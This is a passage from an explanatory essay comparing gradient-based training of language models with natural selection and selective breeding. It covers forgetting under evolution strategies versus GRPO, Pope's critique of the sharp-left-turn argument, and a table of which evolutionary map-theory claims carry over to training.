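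This drift can affect other behaviours. After training on four tasks in turn, the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. Its score on a test of following instructions rose 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell 1.3 with GRPO. Hoy and colleagues also cite *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), which reports substantial forgetting in two smaller models. But when the weights moved the same distance, the GRPO direction damaged general abilities more than evolution strategies or random noise did. GRPO may have fewer side effects partly because it doesn't need to move the weights very far.

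### Is selective breeding a better comparison?

Some writers on AI safety prefer to compare training with selective breeding. A breeder decides which traits count and controls the animals' surroundings, much as a developer chooses the training data and rewards. People bred dogs for how they behaved in particular settings, not for reproductive success in general. Lande's equation, which describes how selection for one trait changes others as a side effect, also applies to breeding as well as natural selection.

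The comparison with breeding better explains who sets the goal, but not how the changes arise. A breeder still has to wait for useful variants and can only accept or reject whole animals, while gradient descent adjusts every weight in response to every example. Breeders also rely heavily on genetic differences already present in a herd, and a single network has no such variation in its weights. Reinforcement learning is somewhat closer to breeding, because the model produces several answers (eight per question in the GRPO runs by Hoy and colleagues) and training reinforces the better ones. But the selection is between answers, and gradients still determine how the weights change.

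Another objection to comparing gradient training with breeding or natural selection is that those processes change genomes, and each animal then learns from scratch. Pope (2023) makes this objection in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, which criticizes predictions that AI systems will suddenly become much more capable, as humans did. Pope roughly estimates that a human brain makes 1.2 billion learning updates in a 20-year generation, and without culture all of that learning would disappear at death. Gradient training changes the weights that produce the behaviour and keeps the results, so it is more like learning within a lifetime. Meta-learning is an exception because it selects starting weights for how well they learn.

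Developers can choose a reward, as breeders choose a trait, but people can't freely choose what their brains find rewarding. The comparisons with breeding and with the brain therefore capture different parts of training. Pope's rule is to drop an analogy with evolution if the mechanism behind it is missing from AI development. For the theory of genotype-phenotype maps, this means asking whether each claim depends only on the map or also on random mutation.

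| Claim from map theory | Under gradient training | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral sets differ greatly in size, and the largest contain simple functions | Survives, for architectures with a simplicity bias | It describes the map, not the search |
| Selection on one trait also changes correlated traits | Survives for small steps | Overlaps between gradients replace genetic covariances |
| Common phenotypes appear first | Needs changing | It holds roughly for training from random weights and for rewards on sampled answers, but supervised training can target rare behaviours directly |
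| Large neutral sets help a system find new phenotypes | Needs changing | Evolution strategies drift through flat directions, but plain gradient descent can stop moving |
| Evolvability is the number of phenotypes one mutation away | Needs changing | Real-valued weights require a maximum distance, and the result depends on the search method |
| A search cannot cross a fitness valley | Needs changing | Momentum or wide noise can carry it across |
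| Waiting time is inversely proportional to a phenotype's frequency | Fails for supervised training | The slope towards a rare answer can be as strong as the slope towards a common one |
| Conditional complexity limits the probability of reaching a new phenotype | Fails as a limit on training | The bound applies to random changes, and gradients can repeatedly favour an improbable direction |
| A small change almost never affects a few critical directions | Fails | The training data can point the gradient along them |
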